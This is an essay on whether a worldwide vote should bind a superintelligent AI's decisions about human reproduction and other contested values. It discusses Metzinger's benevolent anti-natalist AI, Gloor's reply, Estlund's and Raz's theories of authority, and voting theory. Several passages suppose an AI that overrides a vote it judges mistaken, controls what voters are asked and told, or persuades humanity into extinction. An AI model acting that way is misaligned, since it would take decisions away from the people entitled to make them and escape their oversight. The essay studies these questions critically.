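# Worldwide votes as a constraint on a superintelligent system's decisions about reproduction and other contested values

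## The proposal, and human reproduction as its test case

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Nobody has built one as of October 2026. If somebody did, the system might be able to change who is born and how many people are born, by persuasion, payment or force, and it might have reasons for doing so that people would struggle to rebut. One proposal is that it may act only within limits that humanity sets in a worldwide vote. The proposal would also cover other matters on which people's values conflict, such as whether to rebuild the human brain so that people suffer less, or whether to interfere with the lives of wild animals.

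Definitions of superintelligence vary somewhat. In September 2026, members of the US Congress introduced two bills that would ban it, neither of which has become law. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the proposed ban covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields and AI that could destroy or disempower humanity. A system could be dangerous enough to meet that definition without being wise about anything. The harder puzzle is a system that does know better. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", but that is a forecast.

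Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend for it. The work is partly technical and partly normative, since somebody has to settle what the goals and limits should be. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates "epistocratic" approaches, in which people with supposedly superior knowledge set an AI's limits from the top down, from "democratic" approaches, which start from public input. The paper also warns that a procedure that collects public input can still be democratic in name only, depending on how its designers turn that input into limits.

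A worldwide vote is a democratic approach in this sense, and it is naturally suited to value-laden decisions, on which people who agree on the facts can still disagree because they value different things. How many people an island can feed is mostly a factual question. Whether it would be better for more people to live there, each with a little less, is a value-laden question that even a perfect survey of the island's soil would not settle.

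Of the AI companies, OpenAI has come closest to stating the proposal. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems", but admitted that they did not yet know how to design such a mechanism. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes and not by AI labs alone, but again gave no procedure. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* expresses the hope that "the institutions of the world" will agree on wide bounds, which could mean that governments negotiate them without a vote.

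Other proposals call for public control without a ballot. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) argues for a citizens' assembly, a group drawn by lot that hears evidence and deliberates, to represent humanity's diversity and set the pace of AI development. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes that no established literature directly addresses a bounded governing role for a superintelligence. Most claims about a world vote on such a system's decisions therefore rely on philosophical argument, theorems about voting in general, or analogy with votes on other things.

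### Metzinger's thought experiment

Reproduction makes a good test case because a philosopher has already worked out how a well-meaning system might decide against it. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Thomas Metzinger (2017) asks readers to assume a superintelligence that outperforms humans in every domain, including moral reasoning, and that humans accept as an authority on ethics. It is benevolent, and Metzinger stipulates that there is no alignment problem, because the system fully respects our interests and the values we gave it. This rules out the usual explanations for an AI system doing something terrible, which are that it malfunctioned or that someone gave it bad goals.

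The system then studies us. It finds that sentient beings on Earth experience far more suffering and frustrated preferences than they could ever discover for themselves, because evolution equipped them for self-deception. It also finds that biological creatures almost never reach even a neutral balance of good and bad experience over a lifetime. Metzinger presents the claims so far as factual.

The system knows that people count maximizing happiness among their highest values, and it respects this. But it notices that suffering is more than the opposite of happiness, because suffering comes with an urgent demand for change and a sense of losing control, and joy has no counterpart to either. Most people vaguely recognize this difference, since they think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a happy person happier. The system infers from such patterns that people implicitly hold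 a still higher value, minimizing suffering. It adds that nobody can suffer from their own non-existence, and it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet.

This is a form of anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong, or bad for the person created, to bring new people into existence. The system expects humans to disagree because of what Metzinger calls "existence bias". Humans will do almost anything to prolong their own existence because evolution built that goal into their nervous systems, so they would reject the conclusion however good the argument for it. The story ends when the system "decides to act benevolently".

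Metzinger leaves open what the system would do next. He notes that anti-natalists generally do not call for killing anyone, and that they would ask people to refrain from having children so that humanity ends peacefully. Later he imagines the system gently trying to convince us. He does not discuss whether a system that failed to convince us could then pay people not to have children, or forbid them to, which is where a vote would matter most.

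Metzinger writes that the scenario "is not a prediction" and attaches no probability to it. He offers it as a tool for thinking, and claims only that one can describe such a system without contradiction. He also concedes that the premise that suffering predominates "might be false", or that people might make it false through meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology, perhaps with the system's own help in redesigning their brains. He calls this last possibility "Scenario 2". The essay contains no evidence that human lives go badly on balance, so it should not be cited as support for that claim.

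Even if the premise is true, much remains undecided. Metzinger asks what metric for suffering the system would use, and whether it would give the avoidance of suffering absolute or only relative priority. Suppose a life contains 10 units of joy and 2 of suffering, and suffering counts *w* times as much as joy. The life's value is then 10 − 2*w*, which is positive if *w* is below 5 and negative if *w* is above it. If avoiding suffering has absolute priority, no amount of joy can outweigh the suffering. Two people, or a person and a superintelligence, could therefore agree on the amounts of joy and suffering and still disagree about whether anyone should start such a life.

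### Gloor's reply

Lukas Gloor is a fairly sympathetic critic in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*. He thinks the idea of existence bias has substantial merit and sees many reasons to rank reducing suffering above creating happiness, but he objects that a view which counts only experiences leaves out people's life goals. Metzinger imagines a system that does ethics better than we do, and Gloor's main complaint is that "doing ethics" is underspecified. Somebody has to tell the system what ethics is before it can be good at it, and Gloor strongly suspects that there is no uniquely correct way to do so.

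Teaching by example does not avoid this, because someone has to pick and label the examples and decide what the system should infer from them. If it infers people's values from their choices, then, as Gloor points out, it can never conclude that people are biased, since whatever they choose counts as what they value. Such a system would find no bias in billions of people's choices to have children. If it works instead from extrapolated preferences (what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer), it might well find an existence bias. But there are many ways to resolve the conflicts within one person's mind, and they may give different results. The same human data could thus lead to anti-natalism under one design and its rejection under another, depending on the judgment calls of the system's creators.

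Metzinger might answer that he never assumed there were moral facts for the system to consult. He says explicitly that normative sentences have no truth-values, and that the system only looks for the best way of making our own intuitions consistent. This seems to strengthen Gloor's point. If no fact determines which way of making intuitions consistent is correct, then choosing one is a value judgment, and someone makes it when they design the system. A philosopher who believes in moral facts could at least say that the system had discovered something, although its creators would still have had to design it to look for the right thing.

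If Gloor is right, stipulating that the system is aligned means that fewer people make the decision about births, and they make it earlier. That is a reason to ask a wider public, and perhaps to ask before the system is designed, because the important choices go into its design and a vote on its conclusions might come too late.

Gloor arrives at a question that resembles one on a ballot. Suppose someone offered to extrapolate our values with the help of a benevolent superintelligence that would do exactly what we intended. Would we leave a BAAN-like outcome possible, or would we veto it in advance and treat the preference for continued existence as an axiom that no argument may reclassify as a bias? He sees a risk either way. People in the past had serious moral blind spots, and a veto could make ours permanent. But an inquiry that held nothing fixed could arrive at "progress" unrelated to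 anything we now care about. He allows that we might accept a shocking conclusion if the system could persuade us of it by argument alone, without trickery. If it could not, people who trust their own sense of which outcomes are unacceptable could fairly say that the system had only carried out its makers' interpretation of ethics.

His own first criterion for a good future is that support for it should be as broad as possible. He thinks this most probably rules out universal anti-natalism but could permit Scenario 2, if the details look good from a wide range of perspectives. Metzinger is gloomier and predicts that humans would declare war on an anti-natalist superintelligence, and probably on one that pursued Scenario 2. Neither man offers data on what people would accept.

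### Why births are hard to vote on

A worldwide vote on ending all births would almost certainly fail. Metzinger expects that the large majority of people would never accept the idea, and there is little reason to doubt him. His scenario raises the question of whether the result should bind a system that, by stipulation, knows the voters are mistaken. The answer depends on legitimacy, which is the right to make a decision that binds others, whether or not the decision is correct or popular. Superior knowledge may or may not confer that right. The result of a vote on milder measures would be harder to predict, and the disagreement might be just as deep.

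The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, describes a case that shows how deep the disagreement goes. A highly persuasive superintelligence convinces everyone that birth is always a net harm. People stop having children, and over 120 years the species dies out. Torres calls this unlikely but not impossible, and asks what would be bad about it. On what Torres calls "equivalence views", the badness of extinction depends entirely on how it comes about, so if the arguments were good and nobody was coerced, there would be nothing to object to. On "further-loss views", extinction is also bad because of everything it would prevent from ever happening. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, held such a view and called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". "Pro-extinctionists" think that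 being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. People on all sides can accept every factual detail of the case, so more information would not resolve their disagreement.

Births also differ from most of what governments put to a vote. Unlike a vote on a shared road, a vote on births lets a majority decide what other people may do with their bodies and families. Whether to have a child is among the most intimate decisions people make, and many would place it in a protected sphere of individual choices that a collective vote may not override.

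Mistakes may also be permanent, depending on the policy. As Torres notes, extinction does not require everyone to stop having children, because fertility that stays below replacement level would eventually cause it. Suppose each generation were three quarters the size of the one before. Starting from 8 billion people, the population would take about 43 generations, or close to 1,300 years, to fall below 40,000, the high end of Torres's range for the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to persist. Voters would therefore have centuries to change their minds. If births stopped entirely, hardly anyone would be young enough to conceive after about fifty years, and a later vote to start again would be useless unless reproductive technology could overcome this.

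The people whom a decision about reproduction affects most, if it affects them at all, do not exist yet. They cannot vote, and the result helps determine whether they will ever exist. A vote on pensions also affects future people, but it does not usually decide whether there will be any. It is not obvious that anyone now alive can speak for them. Nor is it obvious that a person who is never born has lost something, and anti-natalists and further-loss theorists disagree about this.

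### Three options and three kinds of vote

A vote is easier to picture with less extreme choices than Metzinger's. Suppose the system could do one of three things. Under option N, it would not intervene in births. Under option V, it would offer voluntary incentives, such as a yearly payment to people who have at most one child. Under option C, it would impose a binding cap on births, enforced by penalties or physical controls. A cap of zero would put Metzinger's conclusion into force, while a generous cap might hardly restrict anyone. People could refuse V but not C. Even so, a large enough payment could shrink the population faster than a loose cap would, and a very poor family might not feel free to turn it down.

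The phrase "subject to a worldwide vote" could then mean several things. In a permission vote, the system may act only if the voters approve. In a veto vote, the system will act unless the voters stop it. The choice between them decides what happens when people are divided or do not vote. Let *a* be the share of all eligible voters who vote for option V, *b* the share who vote against it, and *q* the quota, or the share a side needs to win. Under a permission vote, the system introduces the payments only if *a* is greater than *q*. Under a veto vote, it introduces them unless *b* is greater than *q*. Suppose 45 percent vote for the payments, 35 percent vote against, 20 percent do not vote, and the quota is 50 percent. The system would not introduce the payments under a permission vote, because 45 is less than 50, but it would under a veto vote, because 35 is less than 50. In a worldwide election,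 much of the electorate would probably not vote, so whoever chose between the two kinds of vote might be choosing the result.

A demand for a permission vote can concern whether anyone builds a superintelligence, not only what it does. The statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The buy-in requirement is a permission condition of sorts, though the quoted demand does not specify how to measure buy-in. Meeting it would not settle the case of births, since a public that agreed to build the system would not thereby have agreed to V or C.

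The remaining possibility is to vote on general rules in advance and let the system act freely within them. Altman sketched something close to this in an ABC interview quoted in The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*. Representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions would write a governing document listing what the system should do, what it should not do, and very dangerous things it "should never touch". Altman had representatives in mind, but a world electorate could in principle ratify such a document. For births, the document might forbid C outright and allow V up to some limit. Gloor's veto in advance would also be such a rule.

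General rules spare people from voting on every decision, which matters if the system makes thousands a day, but someone has to interpret them. If the rules forbid coercion, for example, someone must decide whether paying a poor household ten years' income counts as coercion. If the system makes these decisions itself, it partly sets its own limits.

Whichever kind of vote people chose, they would have to get through the same steps, and each step can change the outcome:

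1. They have to fix the electorate. Adults now alive are the obvious candidates, but children, and somehow the people not yet born, also have a claim to standing, which means being among those whose views or interests count.
2. Someone has to write the question. A ballot that offers only N and C hides the existence of V, and power over the options, their order and their wording (agenda control) might well sit with the system, since it can think of more options than anyone else.
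3. Voters need information about what each option would do. The best source may again be the system whose proposal they are judging, and Torres's story shows what a sufficiently persuasive source could do to an electorate.
4. An aggregation rule has to turn many individual rankings or judgments into one collective result. Suppose 40 percent of voters like N best, 35 percent V and 25 percent C, and the supporters of C prefer V to N. If the option with the most first choices wins, N wins. In a straight contest between N and V, V wins by 60 to 40.
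5. They have to set the quota. One half is the familiar figure, and a supermajority quota, anything above one half, makes it harder for a permission vote to authorize an action and harder for a veto vote to stop one.
6. Someone has to carry out the result, and the system has to comply with it. Compliance requires corrigibility, a system's readiness to accept correction, limits and shutdown from those entitled to impose them. Metzinger's system respects our values as it understands them, and nothing in his description settles whether it would also respect a vote that went against its conclusions.

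## Why superior knowledge does not by itself give a right to decide

If a worldwide vote rejected what Metzinger's system concludes about births, the system might have no right to act on its conclusion, even if the conclusion were correct. Being right, being accepted as an authority, and being entitled to rule are different things. In Metzinger's story, people accept the system as an authority on ethics, but nothing in the story entitles it to decide who has children.

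People can accept that a system knows more than they do without accepting that it has a right to decide for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authorities, which give people reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, which give them reasons to act. A doctor giving a diagnosis is a theoretical authority, and a patient can believe the diagnosis but refuse the operation. The entry also describes de facto authorities, which people generally obey because many of them think the authority has a right to rule. They could be mistaken, so even universal obedience to the system would not show that it has that right.

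### The expert/boss fallacy

In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2007) calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that someone has the right to rule because they know better. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones to make. He then asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to a government, let alone to a superintelligence.

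Knowing what a society ought to do does not establish a right to rule it without a further premise connecting the two. In an earlier essay, Estlund allowed that such knowledge seems to give a person some claim to power, though not a conclusive one. He proposes that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to all of them, except those whose points of view are disqualified. He disqualifies the view that one's own race should rule the others, for example, but not every mistaken view. Even if the pope had direct knowledge of God's will, Estlund thinks, it would not follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

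Metzinger's system would presumably answer that people reject its conclusion only because of existence bias. On Estlund's account, however, an objection can count even if it is mistaken. Estlund leaves his list of disqualified views open, so a defender of the system could try to add views that come from deep evolutionary bias. But that would disqualify nearly everybody, and a requirement of general acceptance would then require hardly anyone's agreement.

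In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund rejected the idea that economists should get more votes because they know best. The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out that a majority bosses people around just as much as a panel of experts would. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), but said that some bosses can be legitimate. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best" seems a much better answer than "because there are more of us", and he suspected that Estlund's test was nearly circular. Caplan seems right that numbers alone justify nothing, so even if the system has no right to decide about births, it doesn't follow that a majority has one.

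### Authority as a service

The strongest route to authority without a vote is probably the philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception". Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer is that an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

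- **Normal justification.** People conform better to the reasons that already apply to them if they let the authority's commands guide them than if they do not.
- **Independence.** On the matter in question, it is better to conform to those reasons than to decide for oneself.
- **Dependence.** The commands come from the authority's own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to the people it commands.

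Suppose a couple want a third child, but the system has imposed option C with a cap of two. The system meets the dependence condition if it has honestly tried to weigh the couple's reasons. Raz thinks people can have reasons without believing they do, so if anti-natalism is true, the system may also meet the normal justification condition. The independence condition is harder to meet. Raz values autonomy because people partly create what is valuable in their lives through their own projects, commitments and relationships, such as having children. But he treats autonomy as one reason among others, and a grave enough harm to the child could outweigh it.

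Raz later added that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects". The couple could check the system's record in medicine and have good grounds for taking its advice on fertility drugs. But it is hard to see what record could show that it is reliable about whether the child would be better off not existing. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* notes that a vastly more capable system could also shape the measures people use to judge it.

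Philosophers dispute this added condition. Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work count against it, and Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticizes the theory for including it. Without the condition, however, Metzinger's system could have authority over everyone on Earth without anyone being able to find out that it did.

In *Authority and Expertise*, the philosopher Daniel Viehoff argues that an expert's commands are useful only if people can identify and follow them more reliably than they could work out for themselves what to do. He adds that in a society with many outlooks, citizens will often have no reason to make a policy of obeying experts, or will have reason to obey different ones. A single superintelligence might overcome this problem on factual matters, where its predictions would come true more often than anyone else's. The problem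 would be harder to overcome on births, because a Catholic and an anti-natalist would disagree about what counts as a right answer.

A worldwide vote may have no better claim to authority than a superintelligent system under Raz's service conception. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that this conception cannot explain why democratic decisions should be sounder than others, or why they might bind people for reasons other than their soundness. If authority depends only on helping people act on the reasons that apply to them, a less reliable electorate has a weaker claim than a more reliable machine.

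### Equality, control and reasons people can accept

The philosophers John Rawls, Thomas Christiano and Philip Pettit hold that the right to rule requires more than good decisions. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* applies their theories to a superintelligence and argues that such theories assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds.

Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that the reasons for using that power must be accessible to them. A system whose reasoning no human could follow would fail this test. Metzinger's system would not fail for that reason, because he sets out its argument in a short essay that most people could follow. But the argument ranks minimizing suffering above everything else people value, and a reasonable person can understand that ranking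 and reject it. Someone who thinks extinction would waste what humanity might still achieve is not confused or vicious. The same objection applies to a majority that voted for option C because it accepted the system's ranking.

Christiano requires public equality, which means that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognize. Even if the system gave a farmer's suffering the same weight as a president's, the farmer could not check the calculation, and she would see that her own judgment about her family had no effect on the decision. Giving each person one vote is a cruder form of equality, but one she can recognize.

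Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that a person is free only if nobody can interfere with her arbitrarily, even if nobody does. By this standard, the system dominates people before it does anything about births. Even if it chose option N out of respect for their wishes, they would be able to have children only because it let them. A vote would help only if the system had to obey the result. Pettit also requires that citizens share control equally, so a minority that loses every vote to the same bloc may still have a complaint.

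### If the guardian really is competent

The philosopher Jason Brennan starts from how little voters know and defends epistocracy, or rule by the well-informed. Caplan's blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes an article in which Brennan argues that the law should not let uninformed and irrational people vote, and that epistocracy is at least less unjust than universal suffrage. Brennan answers Estlund by claiming that incompetence is a reason to deny people power over others, much as a defendant could object to jurors who ignored the evidence. He does not need to claim that expertise gives anyone such power.

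This has some force against a worldwide vote on option C. A couple in Peru might well ask why strangers who have never read the proposal should decide how many children they may have. But if the voters are unfit to impose a cap, it does not follow that the system may impose one. Perhaps the couple should decide for themselves. The system would reply that leaving people alone also harms the children born into suffering, but that reply relies on the premise that most people reject.

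People can also easily infer too much from voters' ignorance. Estlund observes that parents do poorly when pollsters quiz them about how to raise healthy, educated children, and that it is hardly absurd to think they could still make good decisions. This does not show that voters are competent, but it does show that failing a quiz is weak evidence against someone's ability to make decisions about her own life, which are the kind of decisions that votes on births concern.

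The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote the classic modern critique of "guardianship", his term for rule by people of superior knowledge and virtue. He argued that guardians would need more of both than anyone could have in practice, and that no identifiable group has shown that it qualifies. Part of this critique would fail against Metzinger's system, because that system would be a competent guardian.

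Other objections remain. Estlund quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that the wiser of two people has a claim to superior weight, but that it is difficult to tell which one is wiser. Other people might be unable to distinguish a competent superintelligence from a merely persuasive one. Even if they knew it was competent, it could not discover whether a life with 10 units of joy and 2 of suffering is worth starting if Gloor is right that there is no uniquely correct way of doing ethics.

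A third difficulty is that people may be unable to dismiss the guardian. Fiduciary theories, which base authority on a duty to act in people's interests, do not require that people choose who governs them, only that they can revoke the arrangement. A superintelligence that people could switch off would therefore have a better claim to authority than one they could not, even if both made identical decisions.

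Suppose, finally, that there are moral facts, that the system knows them, and that people know it does and can still dismiss the system. The case for following it on births would then be strong. The remaining argument for voting would be that self-government has value even when it leads to worse results, and people who believe in democracy could disagree about how much worse the results could acceptably be.

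### Whether crowds judge well

Defenders of voting can also question whether voters collectively know so little. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose an odd number of voters, *n*, choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly. As *n* grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 if *p* is above one half and 0 if *p* is below one half.

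If 10,001 voters are each right 51 percent of the time, on average about 5,101 of them will vote correctly. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically is from this average, is √(*np*(1 − *p*)), or about 50. A correct majority needs 5,001 votes, which is two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 97.7 percent of the time. If each voter is right 49 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 2.3 percent of the time.

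Estlund illustrates the theorem with 1,000 people who are each right 51 percent of the time. He calls a correct majority "almost certain", but the probability is about 73 percent. A world electorate would be so large that tiny differences in accuracy would determine whether the majority was right. With five billion independent voters, the majority would almost certainly be right if each voter were right 50.01 percent of the time, and almost certainly wrong if the figure were 49.99 percent.

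Estlund doubts that we can assume voters do better than chance. People hold systematic views, so their errors need not be random, and a society with systematically racist views could easily do worse than chance on questions about race. Existence bias, if it is real, would be an error of this kind. The theorem therefore cannot settle the dispute between the system and the voters. A huge majority against anti-natalism is strong evidence against it if voters are even slightly more likely to be right than wrong about births, but we would also expect that majority if the system is right about their bias.

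The voters' independence is doubtful as well. Suppose they all rely on one briefing, which is sound 70 percent of the time. Each voter is right 60 percent of the time when the briefing is sound and 30 percent of the time when it is misleading. Average individual accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51, as before. But the majority in a large electorate will almost always be right when the briefing is sound and wrong when it is misleading, so adding voters cannot raise its accuracy above 70 percent. In a real worldwide vote, people would share religions, party leaders and news sources, and perhaps a briefing that the system itself had written.

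The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer and that it is the same for everyone. Whether option V would reduce the world's population by 2100 has such an answer, but whether a smaller population would be better may not. A voter who wants her language to survive and another who wants to save the forests may vote on opposite sides, each correctly by her own standard. The result would then record how many people held each value, which is worth knowing but is not evidence about which value is right. The theorem also needs modification to cover a choice among N, V and C. Extensions to more than two options exist, but Estlund finds their results less striking.

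Hélène Landemore offers another argument for trusting the many, that deliberation among people who think differently can outperform individual experts, however capable. Experts with similar training tend to get stuck at the same point, and someone who sees the problem differently may find a way forward. On option V, an economist might work out what the payments would cost, and a village midwife might point out that husbands would collect the money and wives would bear the pressure. Landemore's argument does not require every participant to be right more often than chance, since people can correct one another before they vote.

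The argument does require people to talk to each other, however, and billions of people filling in ballots may not do so. It also may not extend to a superintelligence, whose abilities might differ in kind from those of any human group. The system might already know what the midwife knows. Diversity would help most if she could tell the system something it had missed, or if it had been misreporting what it knew.

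### What a majority vote supplies

Estlund argues that a vote has authority partly because it tends to reach better decisions than chance would. If a vote mattered only because it treats people equally, a coin toss would do just as well. He points out that a coin toss gives everyone the same zero chance of changing the result and costs much less. Yet hardly anyone would accept a coin toss on option C. On his view, which he calls "epistemic proceduralism", a decision binds people because of the procedure that produced it, and the procedure has this authority partly because it is reasonably good at getting things right.

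Estlund's model is the jury. A jailer may not free a prisoner just because he privately thinks the jury made a mistake, but he would have little reason to respect the verdict if juries decided at random. For Estlund, a vote has to be better than random and the best of the generally acceptable procedures, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate procedure available. The superintelligence could therefore be more accurate than the electorate and still lack the electorate's authority. Estlund conjectures that no undemocratic arrangement would pass his test of acceptability. The conjecture is shakier for the whole world than for one country, since many people may see no reason to let foreigners vote on their families.

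A vote can also provide accountability if it can be repeated, because voters can then reverse a policy that turns out badly and dismiss whoever carried it out. This works better for option V than for a total ban on births, which might become irreversible. A vote gives each person an equal say, but a small one, since a single vote in an electorate of five billion will almost never change the result.

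A majority vote does not mean that the people who lost have consented to the result. John Locke based political authority on consent and argued that people can consent tacitly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, later philosophers have doubted that merely staying in a country counts as consent. A. John Simmons holds that silence is consent only if everyone understands it that way, people know how to object, and objecting is neither difficult nor too harmful to them. David Hume compared the citizen who stays in his country to a man whom others have carried onto a ship and who can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea. Some people who lose a national referendum can emigrate, but people who lose a worldwide vote could not escape the result by moving.

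Estlund tries to justify authority without actual consent. If it would be wrong for you to refuse an authority, he argues, your refusal has no effect and you have the same duties as if you had agreed. He calls this "normative consent", and thinks that people would be wrong to refuse a democratic system that meets his conditions. But he accepts that if you wrongly refuse to lend someone your car, that person still may not take it, and that a duty to follow someone's directions does not in itself let them coerce you. Normative consent might therefore give a couple a duty to respect a cap on births without giving anyone permission to enforce it on their bodies. Whether a majority could ever give that permission depends on what rights individuals have.

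### Fair principles and criteria for policy

Disagreement about values also arises earlier, when designers decide what an AI system should aim at. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind argues that the central challenge is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite widely differing moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true moral principles. His argument does not depend on Gloor's suspicion that ethics has no unique answer. Even if there were one, designers would still need principles they could justify to people who had not found it.

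Gabriel considers several ways of finding such principles. One is to look for values that different traditions already share, such as human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. A third is to combine people's actual views by voting or a similar method. These methods might give different results on births. Human rights could rule out option C before anyone voted. The veil of ignorance is hard to apply to the question of whether anyone should exist, which is the question Metzinger's system faces, because people who imagine that they might occupy any place in society already assume that they will exist.

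Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, avoid choosing among moral theories. They ask what should matter more than it does today, on many different outlooks, if superintelligence were on its way. They arrive at twelve criteria for policy, in four groups:

| Group | What policy should provide |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Rapid progress toward safe superintelligence and its benefits; techniques that make the system behave as intended; drastic stabilizing measures if catastrophe would otherwise follow; limited chaos and conflict |
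| Allocation | Some benefit for everyone exposed to the risk; a small share of resources for values that are cheap to satisfy and meet little opposition; reasonable continuity in who holds wealth and power |
| Population | No mistreatment of sentient digital minds; coordination and foresight in creating new beings |
| Process | Wisdom, technical understanding and thinking from first principles; an ability to decide quickly, or else to slow AI down; rules that can adapt |

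Some of the reasoning behind these criteria favors spreading power widely, though none of them requires a vote. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share the risk from superintelligence, so fairness gives her a claim to some of the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own lives than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives. This supports guaranteeing individuals some power whatever the majority wants. The criterion about values that take few resources to satisfy could also help people who lose a vote. If a minority wanted large families and the only objection was the cost, a very rich world could pay for them.

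Bostrom and colleagues say that an unlimited right to reproduce is hardly defensible where population growth threatens to push incomes down to subsistence. Their main example is digital minds, which could copy themselves very quickly. Human populations grow far more slowly, so the population criteria give much weaker support to a cap on human births, and therefore to option C.

They are more skeptical about political participation than most democrats would be. Voting can bring in information and make sure that different interests count, but a superintelligence might gather the information and infer the interests without asking anyone. They do not predict whether participation would still be valuable for its own sake or would come to seem "quaint and perverse" if it only made outcomes worse. They argue that people would have to re-examine norms like participation and consent, partly because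 a sufficiently persuasive AI could get almost anyone to agree to almost anything.

A worldwide vote would not fit the criterion of quick decisions well, unless people slowed AI down enough for slower procedures to work. Spending a year organizing a vote on births would do little harm if Metzinger's system is wrong, but if it is right, more than 100 million people would be born in that time into lives that nobody should have started.

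## Who votes when the decision affects everyone and settles who will exist

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) argues that we cannot leave the details of a worldwide vote to a superintelligence by telling it to find out what humanity wants and do it, because humanity has no single collective view. It has many, and which one emerges depends on three choices: standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to identify those views), and aggregation (how to combine them).

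The system cannot settle these matters by asking people, because it would first need to decide whom to ask, how to ask them and how to combine their answers. Baum points out that democracies have the same difficulty over "who gets to vote on who gets to vote". American women, for example, first won the vote when men voted to give it to them.

How people's preferences are measured can matter as much as whose preferences count. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6 percent (caring more about the future than the present) to infinity (not caring about the future at all), and much of the spread seems to come from how the researchers measured discounting. Preferences about reproduction would be similarly hard to measure. If a woman says in a survey that she wants three children and then has one, her answer and her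 behavior support different conclusions about what she wants. A ballot would add a third measurement, and she might vote with other people's families in mind.

Baum concludes that designers who follow society's views still impose some of their own. He also thinks the claim that crowds choose better is circular unless the standard of "better" comes from outside the crowd. His argument is strongest where different electorates would give different results. A proposal to end all births would presumably lose whether or not 16-year-olds could vote, but the result on option V, the voluntary payments, might well depend on the voting age.

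### The boundary problem

Political theorists call the question of who should belong to an electorate the "boundary problem". A vote alone cannot settle it, because that vote would need an electorate too. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) gives the example of Northern Ireland. A unionist may want the whole United Kingdom to decide the territory's future, and an Irish nationalist may regard that electorate as a kind of international gerrymandering. Both can be committed democrats, and another referendum would not resolve their dispute because they would still disagree about who should vote in it.

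The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot solve the problem. Arrhenius replies that Whelan confuses democracy as a practical method of deciding, which needs an electorate in advance, with democracy as an ideal for judging methods and electorates, however they came about. This seems right, but someone would still have to pick the first world electorate without a vote. Other people could then say how far it fell short of the ideal.

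Arrhenius's candidate for the ideal is the all-affected principle, under which people should have influence over decisions that relevantly affect them. He imagines that the US government plans a nuclear test and holds a referendum on where to do it. A test in Nevada would expose Americans to fallout, while a test near the Mexican border would expose Mexicans. Americans vote for the border. If existing states are the right electorates, there is nothing undemocratic about this result, even though Mexicans had no vote.

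Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, takes the principle further by including everyone whom any possible decision, arising from any possible agenda, would probably affect. Otherwise the organizers would have to know the outcome before they could draw up the list of voters. Ideally, then, everyone in the world would vote on everything. Goodin isn't worried about including too many people, because he assumes that those with no interest at stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel each other out.

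The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to everyone whom a decision binds. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) distinguishes two versions. In one, people are subject to a rule if it threatens them with sanctions, and in the other, if it claims authority to command them. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, argues that this principle would also extend the vote well beyond national borders, because states now claim the right to punish foreigners abroad for offenses such as counterfeiting and terrorism. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that it works best as part of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it anyway.

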